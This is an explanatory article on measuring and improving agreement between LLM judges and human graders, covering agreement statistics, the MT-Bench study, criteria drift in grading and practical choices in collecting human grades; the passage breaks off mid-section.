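# Aligning LLM judges with human grading criteria

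## What an LLM judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to grade or compare outputs, usually those of another language model. Developers use judges to find faulty answers among thousands and to decide whether a new version of a product is better than the old one. They can rely on a judge's verdicts only to the extent that the people responsible for the product would have given the same ones. To measure this agreement, some of those people grade a sample of the same outputs, and the developers compare the two sets of grades.

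### What a judge receives and returns

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, had a language model pull symptoms, medication and similar details out of transcripts of calls between doctors and patients. Nothing in the resulting notes was supposed to identify the patient. A judge that checks this could receive one note at a time, together with instructions like these:

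> Read the note below, which summarizes a call between a doctor and a patient. Fail it if it contains anything that could identify the patient, such as a name, an address or a phone number. Explain your decision in one sentence, then write PASS or FAIL.

For a note that begins "Mrs. Alvarez reports migraines", the judge should return something like "The note contains the patient's surname. FAIL." A short program reads the last word as the verdict. The explanation is for people, who can often tell from it whether the judge misread the note or the instructions.

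Some LLM judges grade each output by itself, and others compare two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts for both formats. With the grading prompt, the judge reads a question and a single answer and rates the answer from 1 to 10. With the comparison prompt, it reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparison can pick up small differences that separate ratings miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models under test, and the result doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use. Ratings avoid both problems, though they may shift when developers replace the model behind the judge.

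### Criteria, rubrics and grades

A criterion is one property that people grade an output on, such as "contains no personal information". A rubric sets out the criteria in writing and describes what earns each grade. An assertion is a pass-or-fail check that implements a criterion, either as code or as a prompt to an LLM judge. Shankar and colleagues used both kinds for the medical notes. Code counted the words and looked for six required fields, and an LLM checked for personal information. A human grade is a person's verdict on an output, and the judge's verdict is compared with it. In their tool, a human grade is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the whole output, which is quick to give but does not record which criterion a bad output failed.

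Judge alignment is how closely a judge's verdicts match those of the people whose standards it is meant to apply. In AI safety, "alignment" more often means that a model's goals match what its developers or society want. A model with acceptable goals can still grade badly because the rubric is vague, and close agreement with human graders on medical notes is no evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

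### Why people use judges, and why they check them

Human grading is slow and costs money. Zheng and colleagues paid their labelers, the people who graded outputs, $20 for every 20 questions. Ordinary software is cheap but can check only what a programmer can specify. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference answer, but a good answer to an open question may share few words with the reference.

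LLM judges have spread quickly as a result. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. In industry, human review is still somewhat more common than LLM judges. LangChain, a company that sells tools for this work, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering* report on agents, systems in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks. Among organizations that evaluate their agents, 53% use LLM judges and 60% use human review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found 52% and 74% for agents already in use, but only 31 respondents answered that question.

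A judge needs checking because it is a language model following a prompt, and small changes in the prompt's wording can change what it does. It can also get the facts wrong. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two answers, $115 and $295, to a shopping problem whose correct total is $280. It worked through the sum, got $295 and declared that answer correct, although it got $280 when it solved the problem without seeing the two answers.

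The best current models rarely make this mistake, but accuracy varies widely between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct in 96% of cases, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model that they count among the widely deployed judges, in 65%. Judges can also favor an answer for its position, length or resemblance to their own writing. Even so, of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection that used a judge, only 254 compared it with human judgments.

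### Four measures of agreement

When people and a judge both grade outputs pass or fail, each output falls into one of four cells. In the invented example below, people reject 10 of 100 outputs, and the judge passes all 100.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **People call it good** | a = 90 | b = 0 |
| **People call it bad** | c = 10 | d = 0 |

The most common ways to sum up such a table are these:

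| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement: share of all outputs with matching verdicts | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 90% |
| Coverage: share of the bad outputs that the judge fails | d / (c + d) | 0% |
| False failure rate: share of the good outputs that the judge fails | b / (a + b) | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa: agreement beyond chance | (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0 |

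A judge that passes every output is useless for finding bad ones, yet its raw agreement is 90%. Its coverage of 0% reveals the problem. Coverage needs to be reported with the false failure rate, because a judge that failed every output would have 100% coverage.

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each grader gave verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the outputs. In the example, people call 90% of outputs good and the judge calls 100% good, so by chance both would say "good" in 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of cases and "bad" in 0.1 × 0 = 0% of cases. Chance agreement is therefore 90%, the same as observed agreement, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

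Shankar and colleagues also define coverage and the false failure rate for a set of assertions, which fails an output if any assertion in it does. Adding an assertion can therefore raise either measure but never lower it. Their tool calculates an alignment score as the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, so the score is high only when coverage is high and the false failure rate is low.

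When one verdict dominates, the agreement expected by chance rises toward the observed agreement, so kappa falls even if the graders agree on the hard cases. This matters in practice because bad outputs are often rare. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, discusses the problem under its older statistical name, the "high-agreement, low-κ paradox".

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) give a real case with 83 rule violations among 1,000 outputs. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly failed 133 of the 917 acceptable outputs. Judge B caught 47 violations and wrongly failed 69 acceptable outputs. Judge B has higher raw agreement (90% versus 85%) and higher kappa (0.42 versus 0.38, calculated from these counts), although it missed 36 violations and Judge A missed 20.

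Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because they want to compare models by how often each breaks the rules. A judge shrinks the true difference between two models, multiplying it by (coverage minus false failure rate). A true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as about 6 with Judge A and about 5 with Judge B. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, which is 0.81 for Judge A and 0.75 for Judge B. A team for which every false alarm takes an hour of a specialist's time might reasonably choose Judge B. Since no single figure can show which judge is best for every team, there is good reason to publish all four cells.

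### The MT-Bench study

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges goes back to Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups in areas such as writing, math and coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs. So did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues then calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen labeler, and how often two labelers agreed with each other. For answers to the opening questions they found:

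| Who agrees with whom | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a labeler | 85% | 66% |
| Two labelers | 81% | 63% |
| A labeler and the majority of labelers | 90% | 81% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 33% |

People often cite the 85% and 81% as proof that GPT-4 agrees with humans as well as humans agree with each other. That reading is fair, with some reservations. Both figures leave out ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the labelers, including those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, GPT-4 agrees with a labeler 66% of the time, while two labelers agree 67% of the time.

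The calculation also slightly favors the judge, as Zheng and colleagues point out in an appendix. Suppose two labelers prefer answer A and a third prefers B. Only one of the three pairs of labelers agrees (33%), while a judge that votes for A agrees with two of the three labelers (67%). Zheng and colleagues therefore added labelers' agreement with the majority vote as an upper limit. This limit is generous because each labeler's own vote counts toward the majority, but GPT-4 is 15 points below it when ties are included. Agreement also depended on how hard the choice was. It rose from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% where one model was much better, so a different mix of models would have produced a different overall agreement rate.

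Agreement between judges and people has changed little in three years, even though models have improved. When Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons in 2026, raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, and kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, but ties probably account for a good part of it, because their raw agreement excludes ties and their kappa apparently includes them. With two equally common verdicts, correcting 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of 0.70. The most likely reason better models do not score higher is that the labelers disagree among themselves, so no judge can agree with all of them.

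### General preferences and one team's criteria

MT-Bench measures whether a judge prefers the answers that people in general prefer, but a team with a product needs to know whether the judge applies the team's own criteria. In another of Shankar and colleagues' tasks, a model wrote product descriptions from customer reviews and had to leave out anything negative in them. Many readers would prefer a description that mentions a zipper that tends to break. A judge that shared this preference would do well on a test of general preferences but pass descriptions that this team wants to reject.

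The MT-Bench prompt could not have revealed such a mismatch. It asks the judge to weigh "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" but return only one verdict, and a judge and a labeler can pick the same answer for different reasons. Zheng and colleagues list combining these qualities into one verdict among their study's limitations.

Studies that measure agreement on each criterion separately find that it varies. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges that graded replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 (Kimi) to 1.00 (Gemini). In a hand-checked group of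 70 papers, Yang and colleagues also found that judges' scores correlated moderately well with people's on overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

Measured agreement also depends on whose grades serve as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%. Agreeing with at least one of several experts is much easier, so readers who see only the 83% learn little about how well the judge matches the standard the experts share.

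A person's own grades can also change. When GPT-4 disagreed with a labeler in the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeler GPT-4's explanation. The labelers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Shankar and colleagues saw people revise their standards without such prompting, simply because they had graded more outputs, and called this criteria drift.

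## Why criteria change while people grade, and whether they settle

Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift in a user study with nine practitioners who had all built systems on language models. The participants were software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Later researchers have adopted the term.

### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

The researchers met each participant over Zoom for 45 to 75 minutes. They supplied 100 tweets and a prompt instructing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet and describe each one in a sentence. The model was to choose only entities covered by a source like Wikipedia and not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of assertions for checking the outputs, and they thought aloud as they worked. They used the researchers' tool, EvalGen, which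 suggests criteria and picks the assertions that best match the user's grades.

Seven participants chose criteria before they graded anything, and two graded five to ten outputs first. Both groups needed criteria to grade outputs, but they often worked out those criteria only when they had to explain what was wrong with a bad output. Those who graded first still revised their criteria when they graded more, and one of them discovered rules that the prompt did not contain. Several participants also changed earlier grades.

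Shankar and colleagues describe two kinds of drift and report both in the same five participants. Sometimes participants saw a new type of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it. At other times they reinterpreted an existing criterion. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output containing any other kind of entity. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns.

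Participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. When a tweet contained #Nike, one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to extract Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked the output for a hash sign and matched the second participant's grades. The first participant had arrived at their interpretation only after grading several outputs. Another participant noticed that the model treated hashtags inconsistently and began to wonder what the rule should be, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

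At the end, participants rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The nine ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria, and five participants said things like "I guess" in a questioning tone as they graded. But the ratings are a poor measure of drift, because a participant with a clear criterion could also give a low rating if the tool had written bad code for it.

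### From nine sessions to a general claim

Shankar and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from these sessions, that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They reason that people need criteria to grade, but some outputs fall outside the criteria they have or get a verdict from them that looks wrong. People then add a criterion or reinterpret one, and which change they make depends on which outputs they happen to have seen.

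The observations behind this are believable. More than half of the participants revised their criteria within 40 minutes, even though the texts were short and most people would call the task simple. Criteria for legal advice or medical summaries are probably no more stable.

However, the claim that it is *impossible* to write criteria fully in advance goes beyond the evidence. The sessions show that these people did not foresee everything, but better-prepared people might have. Most of them were working with a prompt they had not written, for a product that did not exist, and they had probably never thought about the task before that hour. A team that has read its users' complaints for a year starts with more knowledge of the task. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to grade the same outputs again after a break, so they can't separate drift from the ordinary inconsistency of a person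 grading many tweets. They don't report how many criteria or grades changed.

A later study with other kinds of people supports a more modest version of the claim. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and math teaching to write criteria for three scenarios, first after reading only the prompt and again after reading the output. Their criteria also changed between the two stages, so drift is not limited to software developers. However, requiring criteria at both stages invited revision, so the study can't show how often people would revise on their own initiative.

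The same study gives a reason to write criteria early. The experts often wrote criteria as soon as they had read the prompt, and these were mostly about facts and preventing misconceptions. A dietitian, for example, can know which advice would harm a diabetic before seeing a bad answer. People who know a subject can apparently write a good part of a rubric in advance, but they should expect grading to change it.

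### Four reasons why criteria change

At least four different things can make a person revise a criterion, although the word "drift" suggests a single process. These causes have different remedies, and only some will stop on their own.

The simplest reason criteria change is that the person had not yet seen a certain kind of failure. Their standard need not have changed, because they would have rejected such an output on the first day had they seen one. If a failure affects 2% of outputs, someone who grades 20 of them has about a 33% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33), and someone who grades 100 has about an 87% chance. One participant in the tweet study recommended having everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which would catch the common problems but miss many of the rare ones.

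Criteria also change because their wording is vague. An instruction not to extract hashtags as entities has at least two sensible readings, and people may not notice this until they have to choose one to grade an output. Once they write down their choice, the question is settled, at least for them. Two participants chose opposite readings of the hashtag rule, so a team has to make such choices together.

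A person may also hold a standard without being able to state it. Shankar and colleagues attribute some of the mismatches between assertions and grades to such tacit criteria. Someone with a tacit standard could grade consistently and still keep rewriting the criterion because no wording captures what they mean. Better definitions may never fully express the standard, and examples of good and bad outputs can convey more of it.

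The proper-noun case fits none of these descriptions well. The wording was clear, and the participants knew how to apply it and did so, but they relaxed the standard after seeing what the model usually produced. The same output would therefore fail at the start of the session and pass at the end. More grading may not settle the standard, because participants might raise it again if the model improved. It is also unclear whether anyone should want to follow such a change, since the grades would look the same whether the participants had realized that demanding proper nouns throughout was needlessly strict or had grown used to mediocre outputs.

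Szymanski and colleagues found that after reading the outputs, experts, ordinary users and five language models all wrote criteria about features they saw there. The experts also reacted to errors and the ordinary users to gaps, but the language models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written by a model alone could end up fitted to flawed outputs.

A team could help tell these causes apart by having people regrade some early outputs without seeing their old verdicts. If the verdicts stay the same even though the written criteria have changed, the graders probably had the same standard all along and the new wording describes it better. If many verdicts change in the same direction, either the standard has changed or people have settled on a new reading of a vague rule.

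### Sadler's argument against fixed lists

Teachers knew this problem long before language models were used for grading. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argued that even the most carefully written list of fixed criteria can miss what makes a student's work good.

Sadler compares two ways of grading. In analytic grading, the marker judges the work separately on each criterion and then combines the results by a rule, typically by multiplying each score by a weight and adding them up. In holistic grading, the marker judges the quality of the work as a whole, gives it a grade, and refers to particular criteria only to explain the grade. Universities had been moving toward analytic grading since the mid-1990s because it seemed fairer and more open. In conversations with university teachers, Sadler found six ways in which practice departed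 from the official picture:

1. Markers rarely work through the criteria one by one. They form an overall impression as they read and fill in the separate scores afterward.
2. The total can contradict the overall impression. A brilliant essay may not be outstanding on every criterion, and markers often adjust the scores until the total comes out right.
3. Sometimes the quality of a work depends on something that is not on the list. Markers then can't count it without breaking the promise that they will use only the published criteria.
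4. Criteria that looked distinct on paper blur together in use. Once a marker has scored the first few, there may be little left for the others to describe.
5. Teachers use different lists for the same kind of work, and few people ask whether one list is as good as another.
6. Markers often agree on the grade for a work but disagree about how it did on the separate criteria.

Criteria change partly because every list leaves some out. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from such lists, and that collection was still incomplete. Some essays will be good because they meet a criterion that the teacher left out. Other criteria can't go on any list because nobody can put them into words.

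Adding up scores causes further problems. It lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, even where an experienced teacher would say that nothing could. It also ignores how qualities interact. Two qualities together may be worth more or less than the sum of their scores, and six criteria form 15 pairs. Sadler calls the resulting condition indeterminacy and distinguishes it from vagueness. Teachers can fix vagueness by explaining a criterion better, but explaining the listed criteria does not make up for missing ones.

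Much of this also applies to LLM judges, although the problem with addition takes a different form. If a set of pass-or-fail assertions rejects an output whenever one assertion fails, passing the others can't make up for that failure, so a trivial formatting error counts as much as an invented fact. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study objected to this, saying that some criteria "must absolutely pass" while others could fail without much harm.

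Sadler himself excludes tasks whose criteria fully define quality, which is the most important limit on his argument. His example is an open-ended technical problem in which a solution is good if it works, runs efficiently and handles difficult test cases. A marker can measure all three and has nothing else to assess. Some checks made by LLM judges and assertions are of this kind. A medical note either contains the six required fields or does not, and nobody needs to grade 50 notes to find out what that criterion means. But whether the note summarizes the call well is the kind of open question Sadler had in mind. The claim that people can't complete their criteria in advance therefore applies far more to some criteria than to others, often within a single rubric.

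His evidence is also informal. He gives no figures for how common the six anomalies are, and he assumes that each work has a "true" grade that both methods try to approximate, though he admits that this begs a question. He doesn't claim that the faults of analytic grading justify holistic grading, which has a poor record of its own. A mediocre essay gets a lower grade if it follows several excellent ones, and markers tend to become more lenient or more severe as they work through a large pile. Researchers on marking have usually treated such changes as errors. Shankar and colleagues describe very similar changes as people finding out what they want, and both views may be right about different cases.

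### How lecturers use criteria when they mark

In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while marking two assignments by their own students. None gave marks for separate elements and then combined them. Four had no written criteria or grade descriptions at hand, and two more had them but did not use them to decide on a grade. The other six mostly formed a view first and then consulted the documents to refine or justify the mark. Only one lecturer looked over the criteria before starting.

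Two-thirds of the lecturers compared students' work with that of other students, although official policy in British universities was to judge each student against the criteria alone. One of them found the second assignment so much weaker than the first that he went back and changed the marks to widen the gap. His standard seems to have shifted with the work he saw. Another spent about an hour on each of several poor papers but couldn't say what was wrong with them until after reading a good one. Reading the good paper helped this lecturer explain a low opinion of the others that never changed.

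Bloxham and colleagues conclude that lecturers interpret written criteria through their own standards, which they built from earlier marking and keep adjusting as they mark. The sample is small, half of it came from teacher education, and giving lecturers two assignments at once may have encouraged them to compare the two. But the lecturers were marking real work in their own subjects, so the study usefully complements the one in which nine developers graded tweets.

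Such frameworks also differ from person to person. In *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues examined what 24 experienced assessors in four subjects noticed when they told stronger work from weaker. They differed in the criteria they used, how they ranked those criteria, and how they scored the same work on them.

### Do criteria settle with time?

The tweet study lasted only 40 minutes, and Shankar and colleagues consider whether a few more hours would have let participants see every common failure, make up their minds about hashtags and stop changing their criteria. They doubt it, because participants were fitting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, so new outputs could always prompt new changes. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep arriving and the standard is never completely settled.

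This reply is only partly convincing. If criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, they should keep changing for as long as the outputs surprise people. But an unchanged model with an unchanged prompt, serving much the same users, will mostly repeat its mistakes, so surprises should become rarer, and so should most revisions. The reply does establish that a new model or prompt can lead people to start revising their criteria again.

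Better evidence that standards change over longer periods comes from earlier research on labeling, the sorting of examples into categories to train a machine-learning system. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) gave the name "concept evolution" to changes in a labeler's idea of a category, such as what counts as spam. In a conference talk, Amershi described an experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, and so changed about 37 labels.

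Careless mistakes alone should move about as many pages into a category as out of it. For six of the nine experts, a statistical test showed that the changes did not balance this way, so their idea of the category had probably changed. New material can't explain the shift, because the pages were the same both times. With only two sessions, the experiment can't show whether a third would have agreed more closely with the second than the second did with the first.

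The best sign that criteria settle comes from *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026). Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation spent 35 to 40 minutes scoring records with Attune, a tool that drafts criteria from comparisons between the records. When they first inspected the criteria, five of them added one or two and five deleted one to three. They rarely returned to the list afterward.

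The tool's users had a considerable head start because it had already gone through the records and turned the differences between them into criteria. In a preliminary study, 12 practitioners used a simpler tool that did not do this. They discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Much of the drift in the tweet study may therefore have come from failures that participants had not yet seen, and surveying the whole collection at the start can remove a good deal of that drift.

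Attune's users kept changing how the criteria counted toward the score. One told the tool to give less weight to the number of relevant examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning. Several wanted to edit the definitions of criteria, which the tool did not allow, so they tried deleting a criterion and adding it again with a new definition. In Shankar and colleagues' terms, people had nearly stopped adding criteria but were still reinterpreting them. They may also have accepted the list too readily because it looked complete. Chopra and colleagues recommend following experts over a longer period as new kinds of data come in.

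For a fixed collection of outputs, the list of criteria probably settles fairly soon, especially if people look at a wide range of outputs early. How they interpret and weigh the criteria takes longer to settle, and the experiment with the 200 pages suggests that it can shift within a month even when the material stays the same. To allow for such shifts, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrects its results for changes in people's ratings between two survey waves.

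### What this means for methods that rely on fixed grades

Many methods for improving a judge take a set of human grades as given and adjust the judge to match them. Shankar and colleagues mention AutoCalibrate, which tunes a judge to a large set of expert grades on the assumption that the experts settled their criteria beforehand. If the criteria changed during grading, the set contains verdicts from two standards, and no judge that applies one standard consistently can match them all.

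Suppose that a person grades 100 outputs and relaxes the proper-noun criterion after the first 50. Each half contains ten outputs in which most of the entities, but not all, are proper nouns. The person fails the ten in the first half and passes the ten in the second. Now take two judges that make no other mistakes:

| | Agreement with the grades as given | Agreement after the person regrades the first half |
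|---|---|---|
| **Judge with the strict criterion** | 90% | 80% |
| **Judge with the relaxed criterion** | 90% | 100% |

The two judges score the same against the original grades, so you can't tell from the scores which one applies the person's current standard. An automatic search for better instructions could make matters worse, because it could raise agreement above 90% only by finding some accidental difference between the early and late outputs, which wouldn't help on new outputs. Regrading the first half solves the problem in this example because the person's standard has stopped changing by then.

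Graders can give consistent grades even after their standard has changed. One participant in the tweet study twice gave a thumbs-down to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Telling graders to be consistent may make this more common, leaving the team with grades that reflect a standard the graders no longer hold.

Early grades are still as good as late ones when a criterion leaves nothing to interpretation, such as a word limit or a required field. For open criteria, Sadler suggests a demanding test of whether a list is sufficient, which is to look for outstanding works that do not excel on every criterion and works that are strong on every criterion but not good. For a set of assertions, the corresponding cases are good outputs that fail and bad outputs that pass, and the false failure rate and coverage show how common these cases are. Some will come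 from badly written assertions, and others from a criterion that is missing or that people now interpret differently. To find them, people have to grade each output as a whole as well as criterion by criterion, because grades on the listed criteria don't reflect faults that the list leaves out.

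## Collecting human grades

A judge that matches a set of human grades also reproduces their flaws. Many of these flaws come from decisions the team makes before grading, beginning with the choice of graders.

### Who grades, and how many people

When one person is responsible for a product, that person's grades are the natural standard. Using a single grader also avoids disagreements like the one in the tweet study, where two practitioners read the hashtag rule in opposite ways. But one person can overlook faults outside their field, such as a wrong dose in a medical note, which only a specialist will notice. For criteria about how readers react, such as whether an explanation is clear, ordinary users or paid crowd workers are often better graders than the developers, because the developers already know what the text is supposed to mean.

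Some participants in the tweet study wanted colleagues such as product managers to grade too. Shankar and colleagues suggest handling disagreements by majority vote, or by estimating each grader's accuracy and correcting for it. Both methods produce one grade per output, but the team should also keep the individual grades so that it can later tell a 3–2 vote from a unanimous one.

How many graders an output needs depends on how much they differ. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when all graders give identical scores and falls as the differences between graders grow relative to the differences between items. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k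 graders has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On STS-B, where graders rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, the average of the 12 students' grades had a reliability of 0.98. Solving the formula for r gives 0.79 for a single student. On open-ended answers from MT-Bench, the average had a reliability of 0.90, which implies 0.43 for one student and 0.79 for five. It would therefore take about five students to grade open-ended answers as reliably as one student rates sentence similarity. This estimate is rough because each figure is based on 25 items.

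Averaging grades helps only with accidental differences. If two product managers have opposite preferences about hashtags, the average of their grades matches neither preference, and adding more graders won't fix that. They have to agree on a rule. A team with little time can have the person responsible grade every output and a colleague grade about 30 of them. Their disagreements will show where the team needs a rule.

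### One verdict or one for each criterion

EvalGen, the tool in the tweet study, collects a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down per output because grading every criterion separately would take longer. It treats a thumbs-up as a pass on all criteria and lowers the rank of any candidate assertion that fails the output. A thumbs-down is harder to use because an output can fail any of 15 combinations of four criteria.

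Three of the nine participants struggled to keep all their criteria in mind while giving one verdict, and four asked to grade each criterion separately. Five doubted their own grades on criteria that software checks better, such as word count. There is little point in collecting many human grades for those criteria.

Grading each criterion separately lets a team measure how well the judge agrees with people on each one and find the ones it misapplies. But this takes more time, and people still need to grade the whole output to catch faults that the criteria don't cover. A reasonable compromise is for graders to give the overall verdict first and, if the output fails, mark the criteria responsible. This saves a lot of work if most outputs pass, but if an output can pass despite breaking a minor criterion, graders have to mark the minor criteria on passing outputs too.

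### Pass or fail, or a scale

A pass-or-fail grade corresponds to a decision, such as whether to send a reply to a customer, and a team can calculate coverage and the false failure rate directly from it. But it discards information. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) initially chose a five-point scale for this reason in *Plausibility as Failure*, a study of how people grade chatbots' answers. They ask how a yes-or-no grade could fairly describe an answer with three citations, one of which is off-topic. A narrower criterion, such as "every citation bears on the question", would solve that problem. A scale is more useful when degree matters, for instance when a team wants to know whether its summaries are gradually improving.

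Li and colleagues tested whether the range of the scale affects agreement between people and judges. Each student scored all 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with the scales in random order. Six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Mistral 7B, scored the same items on the same scales. Both students and models could give fractional scores. The researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores for each item, then calculated the ICC between the two sets of averages. This version of the ICC penalizes a constant offset, which ordinary correlation ignores. If people score three outputs 1, 2 and 3 and a judge scores them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.67.

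| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

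Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but the overall lead over the 0–100 scale was only 0.013 and disappeared for some judges. Llama 3.3 agreed with the students equally well on both scales (0.744), and Mistral did better on 0–100 (0.643 against 0.596). With so few items per benchmark, a new sample could easily change the order. The 0–10 scale did poorly more consistently, coming last on five of the six benchmarks and for five of the six judges.

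It is unclear how far the result applies to other teams. All the graders were graduate students, and because they could use fractions, the 0–5 scale was as fine-grained as the others. A 0–5 scale restricted to whole numbers might do better or worse. Li and colleagues also did not test pass-or-fail grades, so their results don't show whether a team should use a scale at all. The kind of task affected agreement far more than the range of the scale did. On every scale, agreement was above 0.87 for similar sentences and below 0.59 for summaries.

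A judge can apply a different standard when the scale changes. Li and colleagues converted all scores to a common range and compared each judge's scores for the same items across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.95 on ToxiGen but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. People and judge should therefore use the same scale, and a team that switches from 0–10 to 0–5 shouldn't assume it can halve the old scores.

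### Reasons and regrading

A grader can explain why an output is bad in one sentence. The two participants in the tweet study who graded before choosing criteria were glad that EvalGen prompted them for these explanations, and four participants wanted the tool to use such comments when it generated new assertions.

Reasons also show where graders disagree despite giving the same grade. The three evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on an answer about laws restricting AI in public schools, but one found it out of date, another found it incomplete, and the third thought it did not address the topic. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of a grader's criteria, because people often form an overall impression and justify it afterward, but a verdict alone gives no indication of those criteria.

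Reasons are also useful when a criterion changes and earlier grades no longer fit it. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers revising a rubric after seeing common errors and then regrading, and they recommend that people reassess outputs in the same way.

Teams rarely need to regrade everything when a criterion changes. A new or stricter criterion can only turn passes into failures, so graders can skip the outputs that already failed. A relaxed criterion can only turn failures into passes. Suppose that 30 of 100 outputs failed, 8 of them because they contained entities that were not proper nouns. If the team relaxes that rule, it needs to regrade only those 8 if it recorded the reasons for each failure, but all 30 if it recorded only a thumbs-down. When a criterion takes on a different meaning, as the hashtag rule did, verdicts can change in both directions, so graders have to regrade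 both passes and failures.

### Which outputs to grade

When failures are rare, graders who are given a random sample spend most of their time on good outputs. To find likely failures, EvalGen scores each output by adding up the pass rates of the candidate assertions that the output fails. An assertion that 95% of outputs pass adds 0.95 to the score of any output that fails it. An assertion that every output fails adds 0, because failing it doesn't help separate bad outputs from good ones.

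Shankar and colleagues compared four ways of choosing 16 outputs to grade: at random, highest scores first, lowest scores first, and alternating between high and low. They used the 84 medical notes, 27 of which were bad, and the 100 product descriptions, 49 of which were bad. Two of the researchers had graded all the outputs. For each method, EvalGen used the 16 grades to select assertions, and the researchers calculated how well the selected set matched the grades of all the outputs. They ran ten trials per method and task, always with the same candidate assertions.

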